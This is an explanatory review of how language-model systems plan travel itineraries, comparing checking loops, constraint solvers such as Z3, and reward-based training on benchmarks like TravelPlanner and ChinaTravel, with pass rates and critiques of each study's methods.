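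Lee and colleagues then gave the eight unsolved requests to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved them all using the same method. On the 1,000 test requests, the smaller model solved 952 and the larger one solved 47 of the remaining 48, so together they solved 99.9%. Using the larger model raised the average cost per request to $0.54 on the validation set and $0.33 on the test set, assuming those averages cover all the requests, which seems likely from their size.

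The difference in method explains only part of the gap between LLM-Modulo's 25% and Mind Evolution's 95.6%. Mind Evolution averaged 174 calls per request, while LLM-Modulo stopped at ten rounds. Neither team ran the other's method with the same model and budget as its own.

### Which parts of the search matter

Lee and colleagues also ran Mind Evolution with four of its components switched off and then added them back one by one:

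| Version of Mind Evolution | Final pass rate |
|---|---|
| None of the four components | 46.1% |
| Adding the critic role | 71.1% |
| Adding task-specific questions for the critic | 76.1% |
| Adding the evaluator's written feedback | 91.1% |
| Letting the model choose varied plans when islands restart | 95.6% |

The stripped-down version did worse than best-of-N, so combining high-scoring plans didn't help when the model didn't first identify their errors. The critic role then added 25 points, although the prompt still didn't include the evaluator's list of violations, so the model must have found many of the errors by rereading its own plans. The written feedback added another 15 points, or 27 plans, but this gain might have been larger or smaller if the researchers had added the components in a different order.

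In every version, the evaluator's output also determined which plans to keep and when to stop. Even the lowest score in the table therefore depends on a program that has the benchmark's rules built in.

Best-of-N left 80 of the 180 requests unsolved after 800 attempts, which suggests that Gemini 1.5 Flash repeats the same errors. If the model had a 5.6% chance of success on every attempt at every request, 100 attempts would solve 99.7% of requests. On the 80 unsolved requests, the model must almost never write a valid plan without help.

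Lee and colleagues think this happens because best-of-N gives the model no feedback, so it can't learn the unstated commonsense rules. Their results on Natural Plan, where the requests spell out the constraints, fit this explanation. Best-of-N did better there than sequential revision, with 77.2% against 74.4% on trips between cities and 69.4% against 62.0% on meeting schedules, but it was 27 points behind on TravelPlanner. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

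### ATLAS: a model as the checker

Choi and colleagues at Google Cloud built ATLAS for a harder problem, in which the system has to find the travel information and work out the rules without access to the scoring code. One copy of the model lists the constraints, and a separate copy checks each draft against that list.

Choi and colleagues print the list for the same Myrtle Beach trip that GPT-4o mini planned in the LLM-Modulo example. One of its ten entries limits the lodging to places with a minimum stay of two nights or less, which the model inferred from the length of the trip. Others require a return to Washington and a total cost of no more than $1,400. The planner happened to choose a different restaurant for every meal, but no entry would have let the checker reject a repeat visit.

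The checker returns one of three verdicts. If it labels the plan valid, the loop ends. If it labels the plan invalid, the planner tries again, with up to three checks per round of searching. If it finds that no valid plan is possible with the information gathered so far, another copy of the model suggests what to search for next. The system can return to searching up to ten times.

With Gemini-2.5-Pro in two-stage mode, ATLAS had a final pass rate of 44.4% on the validation set. The best alternative was PMC, a system that divides the task among several copies of a model, at 23.3%. On the test set, ATLAS scored 35.0%, and the best alternative, Reflexion with search tools, scored 22.7%. The lead shrank from 21 points to 12, perhaps partly because the researchers had developed the system on the validation set. The extra steps also take time. According to the paper's cost table, ATLAS took a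 median of about 4 minutes for a three-day trip and 8 minutes for longer ones, two to three times as long as ReAct. (Elsewhere in the paper, Choi and colleagues give about 6 and 15 minutes.)

In tests of the system's separate parts, repeated checking by a model soon brought little further improvement. A version that searched once and never checked its plan scored 17.8%. One check raised this to 29.4%, but three checks raised it only to 31.1% and five to 32.2%. Allowing one extra round of searching after the three checks raised the score to 40.6%, and allowing five raised it to 44.4%. Choi and colleagues conclude that further checks don't help when the problem is missing information. A checker that overlooks an error once will probably also overlook it again, especially if the rule isn't on its list. Without the list of constraints, the full system scored 30.0%.

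ATLAS's highest score, 84%, comes from the test with live Google searches, but it doesn't measure how well the models check their own plans. Only 26.1% of the first plans passed. Choi and colleagues then told the system which constraints each plan had broken, and the pass rate rose to 69.4% after one round of feedback and 83.9% after two. With the same feedback, ReAct rose from 21.1% to 58.9%. This test also left out the requirements on room type and room rules.

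They describe the feedback as a simulation of a traveller who asks for changes. That is reasonable for a mistake a traveller would notice, such as a missing dinner, but less realistic for an invented hotel, because a traveller might not discover that it doesn't exist until arrival.

### Models that check their own work

Two systems from 2026 build checking into the planning process. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) uses four extra prompts to steer a single model. The model has to write a plan before it uses any tools, compare its progress with that plan after every three rounds of tool use, and try a different approach when a tool fails. Before it answers, it rereads the request, lists every requirement, marks each one as satisfied or not, and fixes what it can.

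Zhang and colleagues tested PIVOT on benchmarks other than TravelPlanner, including DeepPlanning, a newer one with 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. Their experiment is still the most direct comparison of model and program checkers, because they ran the same system with both. In one version, the model judged which requirements it had missed. In the other, the benchmark's evaluator listed the missed requirements without explaining how to meet them. The travel figures are scores combining several measures, and the shopping figures are the share of tasks solved.

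| Model | Travel: ReAct / own checks / evaluator | Shopping: ReAct / own checks / evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3 / 39.8 / 39.9 | 10.8 / 20.0 / 76.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.2 / 53.7 / 57.3 | 25.8 / 37.5 / 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 / 59.8 / 67.1 | 40.8 / 43.3 / 89.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.9 / 76.5 / 82.7 | 43.3 / 48.3 / 94.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.0 / 89.3 / 96.2 | 50.8 / 55.8 / 98.3 |

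Every model did better when it checked its own work than with ReAct alone. The evaluator's reports raised the self-checking scores by another 0.1 to 7.3 points on the travel tasks, and by at least 42 points for every model on the shopping tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 could evidently solve nearly all the shopping tasks, but it couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues rightly call the version with the evaluator an upper bound and not something a developer could deploy.

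The final check contributes more to PIVOT's travel scores than any other part. Removing it lowered the average score by 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for removing the initial plan and 10.8 for removing the repair step. Without the final check, four of the five models did worse than with plain ReAct.

In one analysis of travel planning, 27 of 112 failed runs produced a plan that contradicted something a tool had returned. In all 27, the model had retrieved the correct value but wrote the wrong one when it put the final plan together. A final check is useful partly because a model can catch such errors by comparing the plan with its search results, without knowing any hidden rules.

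Model checkers can also do harm by objecting to correct parts of a plan. Zhang and colleagues examined the critic in SE-Agent, an earlier system that improves plans by revising and recombining them. With weaker models, 99% of the critic's objections were justified, but with stronger ones only 49% were. Some of this drop is expected, because better planners make fewer errors, so false alarms make up a larger share of the objections. Still, of 95 unjustified corrections to plans by Claude Opus 4.6, 40 made the plan worse.

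Jeong and colleagues' State-Centric Decision Process (SDP) checks each step instead of the finished plan. Before each action, the model writes a statement that should be true afterward, such as "the trip has lodging for the second night." After the model acts, a separate check compares the result with the statement. If the statement holds, the system records it as certified and moves on. If several attempts fail, the model rewrites the rest of the plan.

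SDP's final pass rate on TravelPlanner was 65.6% with GPT-4o, only slightly higher than with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. A program filters the options before the model chooses, so few errors are left for certification to catch. The system's question-answering tests have no such filter, which makes them more informative about certification. SDP's final verdict agreed with the correct answer 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue, two benchmarks whose questions require several linked facts.

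Across these studies, GPT-4o did better when software took over more of the constraint checking, although the prompts also differed. It scored 8.3% in one attempt, 23.9% when critics reported its errors, 36.1% when the system also deleted rejected lodgings, and 65.6% when SDP removed unsuitable options in advance.

### The dispute over using the scoring rules

Choi and colleagues object to systems that start with knowledge of a benchmark's constraints and scoring. They argue that a planner in the real world has to discover the rules itself. They direct this criticism at planners that use a constraint solver, but it applies equally to LLM-Modulo and Mind Evolution, which take their checks from TravelPlanner's scoring code.

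The objection is right about comparing scores, because a planner with such a checker has two advantages over an unaided model. It finds out about unstated rules, and it knows when to stop. Best-of-N provides only the second advantage. The model got no feedback, yet its pass rate rose from 5.6% to 55.6% because the evaluator could pick out the one plan in hundreds that passed. An unaided model has to submit a single plan without knowing whether it is correct. The gap between Mind Evolution's 95.6% and o1-preview's 11.7% is therefore weak evidence about which model plans better.

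To get Mind Evolution's test score, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash extract each request's constraints for the evaluator, because the test requests don't provide them in structured form. The leaderboard's rules don't allow this extraction.

The objection is weaker as an explanation of why the loop works. If the gains came mainly from learning the rules, putting the rules in the prompt should help about as much. With Xie and colleagues' notes on the rules in its prompt, GPT-4o produced only one more correct plan out of 180. It produced 28 more with LLM-Modulo, which gave it feedback on which parts of its own plan were wrong. Knowing the rules helped ATLAS more, but it doesn't account for most of the improvement in LLM-Modulo.

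Defenders of program checkers could reply that a real travel company can also write down its rules, such as minimum hotel stays and the customer's budget limit, and should check plans against them. The code is fairly easy to write. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for TravelPlanner and got eight, including those for budget, cuisine and repeated restaurants, that worked as well as the originals after small corrections. Extracting the constraints from a request was also easy. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer several times and took the majority answer, which matched the official constraints on every validation request.

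Both results come from favourable conditions. Gundawar and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo what each critic was for, so they tested whether it could code a known rule, not whether it could think of one. TravelPlanner's requests draw on a fixed pool of requirements, which makes extracting them much easier than it would be from a customer's vague request, such as "somewhere quiet but not boring". A company also needs the relevant data to check a rule, and the live version of ATLAS had to drop the room requirements because it lacked that data.

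A company's checker would also differ from the customer's judgement, which the reply doesn't account for. In LLM-Modulo and Mind Evolution, the code that approves a plan is essentially the code that scores it, so a plan that satisfies the checker is almost certain to count as a success. Few companies would think to forbid a second visit to a good restaurant, as TravelPlanner does, and a customer may care about things that no company has written down. A search through hundreds of plans can also end on one that passes only because of a gap in the code, such as a plan that schedules lunch in Houston after the traveller has flown out that morning. A fairer test would have one team write the checker from the requests and listings alone and another team score the plans with rules the first team hadn't seen.

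The company's position justifies building a program checker, but not treating a score of 95% or 100% as the success rate that customers would see.

### Program checkers and model checkers

A program is a better choice than a model for checking any rule that someone can state exactly and test against reliable data. It adds up prices correctly, applies a minimum stay every time and doesn't raise false alarms unless the code or the data is wrong. PIVOT's shopping results show how much performance drops when models have to judge such rules themselves.

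A model is useful where the rules or the data are less tidy. ATLAS inferred a limit on the minimum stay from the length of the trip and detected when a search had left out the journey home. A model can also read a web page or flag a plan that follows the rules but makes little sense. However, it will miss some errors and sometimes "correct" a good plan, so its findings deserve less trust than a program's. A sensible design would rely on the program for prices, dates and bookings, and use the model to flag possible problems with everything else.

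With either kind of checker, the language model still has to find a way to fix the plan. GPT-4o received exact error reports from LLM-Modulo's critics for up to ten rounds and still failed on 137 of 180 requests. Mind Evolution overcame this mostly by trying far more plans, averaging 174 model calls per itinerary.

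## Translating the request for a constraint solver

The language model translates the traveller's request into formal constraints, and a constraint solver searches for a plan that meets them. The model therefore doesn't have to write the itinerary itself, as it does in a checking loop.

A set of constraints is satisfiable if at least one combination of choices meets all of them. A language model is neither sound nor complete as a solver. A solver is sound if every plan it returns meets every constraint, and it reports that no plan exists only when that is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either returns a plan or reports that none exists.

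### The hotel example as constraints

The invented $600 trip has two open choices, so it needs two variables: *t* for transport (flight or drive) and *h* for hotel (A or B). The costs in dollars depend on them:

T = 300 if *t* is the flight, 180 if *t* is the drive

H = 160 if *h* is A, 240 if *h* is B

Meals and other expenses add $130, and the trip lasts two nights. That gives two constraints:

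Budget: T + H + 130 ≤ 600

Minimum stay: if *h* is A, then 2 ≥ 3

The minimum-stay constraint looks odd because two is never at least three. It therefore holds only if the hotel isn't A.

The solver can then deduce that the hotel must be B, so H is 240 and the budget leaves at most $230 for transport. The flight costs more than that, so only the drive remains, which brings the total to $550.

A solver may also begin with a bad guess. If it tries the flight first, the budget leaves $170 for the hotel, so it must choose hotel A, which violates the minimum-stay rule. The solver undoes the guess and records that no solution includes the flight, so it never tries the flight again. In LLM-Modulo's basic loop, by contrast, the model could return to a hotel that the critics had already rejected.

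Solvers that combine true-or-false choices with arithmetic in this way are called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. Z3, from Microsoft Research, is widely used.

### From request to steps to code

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* describes a system that Hao, Chen, Zhang and Fan built around Z3 and tested on TravelPlanner. It handles a request in three stages:

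1. The model rewrites the request as a list of steps in English, in nine groups such as departure dates, restaurants and budget.
2. The model translates each group of steps into Python code.
3. The code runs the searches for flights, hotels and so on, and gives Z3 the constraints to solve.

For a three-day trip to one city, for example, one step sets the first journey on day 0 and the last on day 2, using the code `And(t_dates[0] == 0, t_dates[1] == 2)`. A five-day trip to two cities has a third journey in the middle, so the model has to add a constraint that places it between the other two.

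The model learns the pattern from three training requests for which people wrote out the steps and the code for them. One is a version of the Colorado trip for five. Its steps create four journeys, 21 meals and three lodgings, each with a number that points to an entry in the search results. They then require all 21 restaurants to be different, each of the four cuisines to appear, and the total cost to stay within $15,100.

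The code loops through the possible combinations of cities and sets up a new Z3 problem for each one, so Z3 doesn't choose the cities. A state with 20 cities has 6,840 ordered combinations of three, so the system first tries cities that have transport from the traveller's home.

The planner receives only the request, as in two-stage mode, but the code does the searching and passes the results straight to the solver. This avoids much of the difficulty of two-stage mode, because the model can't fail to save a flight or add a hotel that doesn't exist.

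The model also doesn't have to guess the benchmark's unstated rules, because Hao and colleagues put them in the examples. The sample code enforces rules such as the minimum stay and uses the benchmark's own price for driving. Choi and colleagues' objection to planners that start with the rules therefore fully applies here.

### Pass rates and running time

The table shows results for three models released by early 2024. The JSON column is for a version in which the model first fills in a form with fields such as budget, cuisine and house rules. (JSON is a standard format for structured data.)

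| Model | Test: plans delivered | Test: final pass rate | Validation: final pass rate | Validation: with JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.4% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4 | 91.5% | 90.2% | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 84.4% |

GPT-4 did far better when translating requests for a solver than when it wrote the plans itself (4.4% on the test set), so the main obstacles were probably the search for a valid combination and the unstated rules. Mistral Large made more coding errors and gained the most from the form.

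With the form, GPT-4 reached 97.0% on the test set. Hao and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison because explaining the fields gives the model more information about the task. The leaderboard bans converting test requests into a structured form, which seems to rule out the whole approach, with or without JSON.

In a test of how much the prompts' exact wording mattered, GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts and examples afresh for each validation request. GPT-4's pass rate was still 86.7%, down from 93.3% (12 fewer plans), so the system doesn't depend on one particular phrasing. The paraphrased prompts kept the same rules and worked solutions, so the test doesn't show how the system would do without them.

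For the validation requests, Z3 took an average of 38 seconds. The whole process took about four minutes, most of it spent writing code, and cost $0.74 per request with GPT-4. The researchers stopped the solver after 30 minutes, and about 15 of the 1,180 validation and test requests (1.3%) reached that limit. Completeness didn't help with those requests, because a plan existed but the solver didn't find it in time.

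The same method worked outside travel. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o one travel example and a short description of each new problem, then tested the system on 25 cases per problem. The table shows how often it found the best possible answer.

| Problem | Best answer found |
|---|---|
| Pick the highest-scoring blocks of given colours | 92% |
| Divide tasks among three robots to finish soonest | 92% |
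| Find the shortest route through ten cities | 100% |
| Route a robot through a warehouse to complete its tasks | 72% |

GPT-4o found the best answer in one of the 100 cases when it had the search tools but no solver. The descriptions gave the model some help with the coding. In the route problem, for instance, they included a reminder to keep each city's number within the valid range.

### When no plan exists

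Suppose the traveller in the invented example has $540 instead of $600. The only combination within budget is now the drive with hotel A, which breaks the minimum stay. A solver can prove that no plan works and return an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of constraints that can't all be met. Here, the core is the budget and the minimum stay. The traveller could resolve the conflict by finding another $10 or asking hotel A to accept two nights.

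In Hao and colleagues' system, every constraint in the code has an English label. When constraints conflict, the Z3 solver returns their labels. The language model reads them, searches for alternatives and suggests a change to the traveller. One request was for a trip from St. Petersburg to Rockford on a day with no flights between them. The model looked up where the traveller could fly instead and proposed a different destination. If the traveller agrees to a change, the model updates the code and the solver runs again.

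TravelPlanner has no impossible requests, so the researchers made 12 requests from its training set impossible and wrote 39 new impossible ones for international trips over Christmas 2023. One of their simulated travellers accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one particular thing, such as the budget.

| Version | 39 Christmas requests | 12 TravelPlanner requests |
|---|---|---|
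| Full system, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Full system, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Without the reasons from the solver | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Without the solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The figures are averages over the simulated travellers. Knowing which requirements conflicted clearly helped on the Christmas requests, where most cases had more than one problem. The gap between the full system and the version without a solver is harder to interpret, because the solver-free version had only one round of suggestions.

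A repair counted as successful if it led to a feasible plan, even if it sent the traveller to a different city. The test therefore measures whether the system can resolve a conflict more than whether a real traveller would be happy with the result. On the Christmas requests, the success rate was lowest for the traveller who refused to raise the budget, at 59.0% after ten rounds.

### What the guarantee covers

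The solver guarantees that a plan meets the constraints in the code, but it can't check whether the code matches the request. If the model leaves out the minimum stay in the $600 example, Z3 can return the flight with hotel A for $590, even though the traveller can't book that plan.

Some translation errors make the constraints too strict or contradictory, so they are easy to notice because the solver finds no plan. When a request said "no shared room", Mistral Large often told the solver to look for lodgings of the type "not shared room", which doesn't exist. In one run, 15.0% of requests ended without a plan, including 7.8% that failed because of this error. Hao and colleagues say the error occurred because the phrase wasn't in the examples, but the printed Colorado example includes a request for no shared rooms and a correct translation of it. They may be referring to the version with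 the JSON form, which has its own prompt.

Errors that make the constraints too loose are more dangerous because the solver still returns a plan. The block problem's description ruled out repeated blocks, but in two of the 25 cases GPT-4o left that constraint out of the code, and the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly. In three warehouse cases, the code confused a station's ID with its position in a list, so the solver minimised the wrong distances. Across the four problems, the system failed on 11 of 100 cases, and in five of those it returned an answer that looked normal.

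Such errors were rare on TravelPlanner. In the test results, the solver accepted 15 wrong plans for Claude 3 Opus, 13 for GPT-4 and 21 for Mistral Large, or between 1% and 3% of the plans it accepted. Far more requests ended with no plan, including 301 for Mistral Large. Since every TravelPlanner request has a solution, these failures must have come from translation errors, crashes or the time limit.

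The rate of wrong plans is low largely because TravelPlanner draws its requirements from a fixed pool, and people had written correct code for nearly all of them. The Christmas requests included new types of requirements, such as preferred airlines, but the researchers added a description of each to the prompt.

Mistakes in the human-written examples can go unnoticed too. The first example is for a trip from March 3 to 7, but its steps search for flights from March 16 to 18. The sample code also appears to use the length of a drive as its arrival time, as if every drive began at midnight.

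A sample of the system's output printed by Hao and colleagues shows this effect. In the plan, three people travel from Atlanta to Minnesota and back. On the last day, they have lunch in St. Cloud, although the taxi to Atlanta takes 17 hours and 19 minutes. If they leave at midnight, they arrive after 5 p.m., and the code then requires lunch to be in the city they are leaving, even though they would have been on the road for half a day by lunchtime.

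The plan's transport is also a poor choice. The travellers had asked not to drive themselves, but they hadn't ruled out flying. The solver put them in taxis for all three journeys, which cost $3,845 of their $7,900 budget. The constraints didn't rank a flight above a long taxi ride. Z3 can minimise a quantity such as travel time, but only if the code includes that goal.

### Requests that people write themselves

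*ChinaTravel* is a harder test of translation because its main test set has 1,000 requests written by people, with a further 154 for validation. The trips are to ten Chinese cities, and the plans include train times, opening hours and travel within the city. A person might ask to spend no more than 1,000 yuan on meals or to reach Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day. TravelPlanner's budget constraint covers only the total cost, and travellers can't set deadlines.

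The researchers created a small Python-like language to score such requests. Its basic functions, for things like an activity's cost or end time, can be combined into new constraints. For the limit on meals, a few lines of code add up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner and compare the total with 1,000.

The benchmark comes with its own planner, which also separates translation from search. A model translates the request into this language and corrects any syntax errors in up to five rounds. A program then builds the trip one activity at a time and backtracks when the trip violates a constraint. The model also ranks the restaurants, hotels and attractions, and the program tries the highest-ranked ones first.

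The planner doesn't use Z3 because the search tools would have to return their results as Z3 variables. The researchers argue that this may be impossible with real booking services, which an outside planner can query but not redesign. Their own search avoids this requirement but isn't guaranteed to find a plan when one exists. It is limited to five minutes per request and generally allots 90 minutes to every meal or visit, so it can miss a plan that requires a shorter lunch.

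The table shows final pass rates with DeepSeek-V3. In the last column, the planner received the correct constraints instead of the model's translation.

| Requests | Model's own translation | Correct translation supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, easy (300) | 52.6% | 74.0% |
| Human-written, validation (154) | 37.0% | 45.4% |
| Human-written, test (1,000) | 23.3% | 31.6% |

On the 154 validation requests, DeepSeek-V3 passed only 2.6% when it planned with tools but without a search program. Leaving the search to a program therefore still helps a great deal, but the scores are far below those on TravelPlanner.

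*ChinaTravel* identifies translation as the main bottleneck, which seems right for the easy requests, where correct translations fixed almost half of the failures. On the human-written test requests, however, correct translations added only 83 successful plans and left 684 requests unsolved. Most of those failures must have another cause, such as the time limit, the fixed durations or a poor ranking of places. The paper describes checking that a solution exists only for the synthetic requests, so some of the human-written ones may have none.

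Translation is still a serious problem, partly because people leave things unsaid. A request for "local cuisine" means one type of food in Shanghai and another in Beijing, and if a family's children can't eat spicy food, the planner should avoid Sichuan restaurants. By the researchers' count, 78.4% of the constraint statements for the human-written test requests involve this kind of inference, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner. When they tested this inference separately, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the right names 76% of the time and GPT-4o 53%.

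The syntax checker also made missing constraints more common, because models sometimes fixed a reported error by deleting the constraint. The number of constraints fell from round to round for three smaller models, and GPT-4o ended up with about two fewer per request than DeepSeek-V3. With a constraint deleted, the code ran without errors, but the search no longer covered everything the traveller wanted.

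Models also had trouble with combinations of conditions that weren't in the prompt. Their code matched the reference's structure in 93% of cases with familiar patterns, but in only 12% with new ones. This measure is probably too strict, since different code can express the same requirement. On the human-written test requests, DeepSeek-V3's own translations led to about three-quarters as many successful plans as the correct translations did. That would be surprising if the model had mistranslated nearly all the unfamiliar constraints.

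Approved plans are also much less reliable on the human-written test requests. The planner delivered plans for 44.6% of these requests but correct plans for only 23.3%, so nearly half of the delivered plans were wrong. Some of the wrong plans were partial solutions that the planner submits when time runs out, and the paper doesn't separate these from plans based on mistranslated requests.

TTG, an earlier travel system that uses a conventional solver, did even worse. It expresses the trip as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. *ChinaTravel* reports that TTG passed 91.7% on TravelPlanner but only 1.29% (two plans) on the 154 human-written requests. TTG had received the correct constraints, so the failures didn't come from translation. The number of constraints grows with the cube of the number of places,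 and even with 22 places and one-hour time slots, a two-day trip has about 600,000. Within 15 minutes, the solver found solutions for 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips.

These results come from old models, so newer ones may translate better. But better translation wouldn't have helped TTG and would have prevented only a minority of the failures of ChinaTravel's own planner.

### Behavior Forest

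*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the explicit constraints but does not use a solver. It uses behaviour trees, a structure from robotics that specifies which actions a program tries and what it does when one fails. A model extracts the constraints from the request, and four trees then plan transport, lodging, meals and attractions in parallel. Each tree calls the model to propose options that meet that tree's constraints. A coordinator adds up the costs, and if the total is too high, it records the failed combination and has the trees propose new options, up to three times.

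In the $600 example, the transport tree might propose the flight while the lodging tree rules out hotel A and proposes B. The coordinator finds that the total is $670 and sends the plan back, so the transport tree switches to driving. As with a solver, the recorded failure keeps the system from trying the same pair again. But it stops after three retries and can't prove that no plan exists.

On TravelPlanner's validation set, Behavior Forest with DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.67% in two-stage mode and 94.44% in sole-planning mode. The coordinator matters a lot, because the two-stage score fell to 75.56% without it. Yuan and colleagues also ran Hao and colleagues' system with the same models:

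| Model, two-stage mode | Behavior Forest | Hao and colleagues' system, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.67% | 85.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.11% | 75.56% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.44% | 33.33% |

The lead is 12 plans with DeepSeek-V3 but only one or two with the other models. The rerun also did worse than the original system, which reached 93.3% with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The prompts had been tuned for other models, and DeepSeek-V3 might have done better with prompts tuned for it.

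Behavior Forest's score may also be too high. Each of the 60 medium requests adds one requirement about room rules, cuisine or room type. The pass rates for these requirements (90.00%, 81.82% and 83.33%) imply nine failures in total, so at most 51 medium plans can have passed every check, but the paper reports a final pass rate of 93.33%, or 56 plans. If 51 passed, the overall score would be at most 88.9%, and the lead over the solver system would shrink from 12 plans to seven or fewer.

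The two systems also fail differently. In the DeepSeek-V3 runs, Behavior Forest delivered a plan for every request, so all its failures were faulty plans. The solver system delivered 162 plans, of which nine were wrong, and returned no plan for the other 18 requests. A traveller who can't easily check a plan might prefer the solver system, even though its pass rate is lower.

On ChinaTravel's human-written requests, Yuan and colleagues report 68.84% for Behavior Forest and 41.56% for their rerun of the benchmark's own planner. If they used the 154 validation requests, as the rerun's score suggests, Behavior Forest scored much higher than the original planner did even when that planner was given correct translations (45.4%). That would support the view that search limited the original planner more than translation did. The researchers plan to release their code only after publication, so the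 result still needs independent confirmation.

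## Training models on the constraint checks

A checking loop or a solver has to run for every request. Developers can instead use the benchmark's checks to train the model, then let it plan without them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

The obvious reward for TravelPlanner is 1 for a plan that passes every check and 0 for anything else. A weak model learns little from this reward because, if it never produces a perfect plan, it gets 0 every time, whether the plan breaks one rule or ten.

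### How Planner-R1 scores an attempt

Zhu and colleagues at LinkedIn gave partial credit when they trained Planner-R1, their name for two trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (8B and 32B). The reward for a finished plan is:

r = format × (λ₁ · commonsense micro + λ₂ · hard micro + λ₃ · commonsense macro + λ₄ · hard macro + λ₅ · pass)

The format term is 1 if the plan follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, so a malformed plan gets no reward. Each micro term is the share of its checks that the plan passes. Each macro term is 1 if the plan passes every check of its kind, and the pass term is 1 if the plan passes everything. The λ weights switch these terms on or off. The dense reward sets all five weights to 1, the category reward keeps only the macro and pass terms, and the sparse reward keeps only the pass term.

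The Colorado request from the start has eight commonsense checks and four hard ones. Four possible plans for it would earn these rewards:

| Plan | Dense | Category | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks two commonsense rules and the budget | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks only the budget | 1 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Only repeats a restaurant | 0.875 + 1 + 1 = 2.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Passes every check | 5 | 3 | 1 |

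Zhu and colleagues point out that all these weightings have the same optimal policy. This is true for a model that can always write a perfect plan, since a perfect plan earns the most under each. For a weaker model, the best behaviour can depend on the weighting. Suppose one model always repeats a restaurant, and another writes a perfect plan half the time and a malformed one otherwise. The first earns more under the dense reward (2.875 against an average of 2.5), but the second earns more under the sparse reward.

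The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same request. The model makes eight attempts, and each one gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and it limits how far one update can go. If a group contained only the three flawed Colorado plans, their dense rewards would average 2.375, and their advantages would be about −1.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Under the sparse reward, all three would get 0, so the model would learn nothing from them.

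Every step in an attempt shares the same advantage, so training makes a good flight search less likely if the plan that followed it was poor. Over many attempts this should even out, because good searches appear more often in good plans.

### What training achieved

The benchmark has only 45 official training requests, so Zhu and colleagues merged them with the 180 validation requests and drew 180 for training, leaving 45 for validation. Most of their training requests therefore came from the original validation set, so only their scores on the 1,000 test requests are comparable with other systems' results.

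The models also received more feedback than the number of requests suggests. Each training step used 16 requests with eight attempts at each, so 500 steps produced 64,000 scored attempts, or about 350 per request.

The table shows final pass rates on the test set in two-stage mode, averaged over five training runs of 500 steps. The last row shows a curriculum that starts with the dense reward, then uses the category reward, and ends with the sparse one.

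| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0.6% |
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Category | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Sparse | 0% | 44.3% |
| Curriculum | 27.1% | 47.0% |

With the sparse reward, the 8B model collapsed in all five runs and ended up delivering no plans. The 32B model learned from the same reward, although its initial pass rate was only 0.6%. At that rate, eight attempts would produce at least one perfect plan for about 5% of requests, which was evidently enough for learning to begin. The differences between the 32B model's four results are not statistically significant.

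Zhu and colleagues count three of the five 8B runs trained with the category reward as collapsed, but the five runs still delivered plans for 99.9% of requests on average, and 48.6% of plans met every hard constraint. The averages and their spread are consistent with about three-quarters of plans meeting all the commonsense rules in two runs and almost none doing so in the other three. Those three models apparently learned to earn the point for the traveller's requirements and then stopped improving. Under the category reward, fixing only one of several commonsense violations earns nothing extra.

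Longer training with the dense reward raised the best average to 56.4% for the 8B model (up to 3,000 steps) and 56.9% for the 32B model (up to 2,000 steps). GPT-5 scored 21.2% with the same tools. The two trained models are effectively tied, but the 32B model needed about 3.5 times as much computation to get close to the top score, not counting the computation used to generate the attempts. These are peak scores, and pass rates fluctuated during training. In one 32B run, the pass rate fell from 44% to 26% before it recovered to 51%.

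### Constraints that still fail after training

Training removed many of the early failures in tool use. Before training, both models tended to call the calculator repeatedly until they reached the 30-turn limit. After training, both used the tools in a more orderly way, and the 32B model learned to look up a state's cities before searching for tickets and attractions.

The budget remained a problem for both models. The 8B model also kept inventing places, but its other common failures all fell below 10% after 800 steps. The 32B model invented far fewer places but still had trouble with accommodation, such as hotels whose minimum stay was longer than the visit. For a party of eight travelling from Fayetteville to New York State on $6,900, the 8B model went over budget, but the 32B model produced a valid plan.

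Unlike GPT-5, the trained 8B model fails mostly on the traveller's stated requirements, which are the benchmark's hard constraints. After 500 steps with the dense reward, 29.1% of its plans met every commonsense rule but broke a hard constraint, while 6.3% met every hard constraint but broke a commonsense rule.

The reward may partly explain why budget violations are so persistent. Planner-R1's budget check is pass or fail, so a model gets no credit for cutting its overspending from $3,000 to $10. HiMAP-Travel's reward subtracts more the further a plan exceeds the budget, but Bui and colleagues don't report a run that isolates the effect of this penalty.

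### Imitating good plans and learning from bad choices

Developers can also train a model without a reward by having it imitate correct plans. This trains the model to predict the next choice in each plan, but doesn't show it what would have happened after a different choice. In the invented $600 trip, the correct plan is to drive and book hotel B. Imitation trains the model to make those choices without showing it that hotel A has a three-night minimum.

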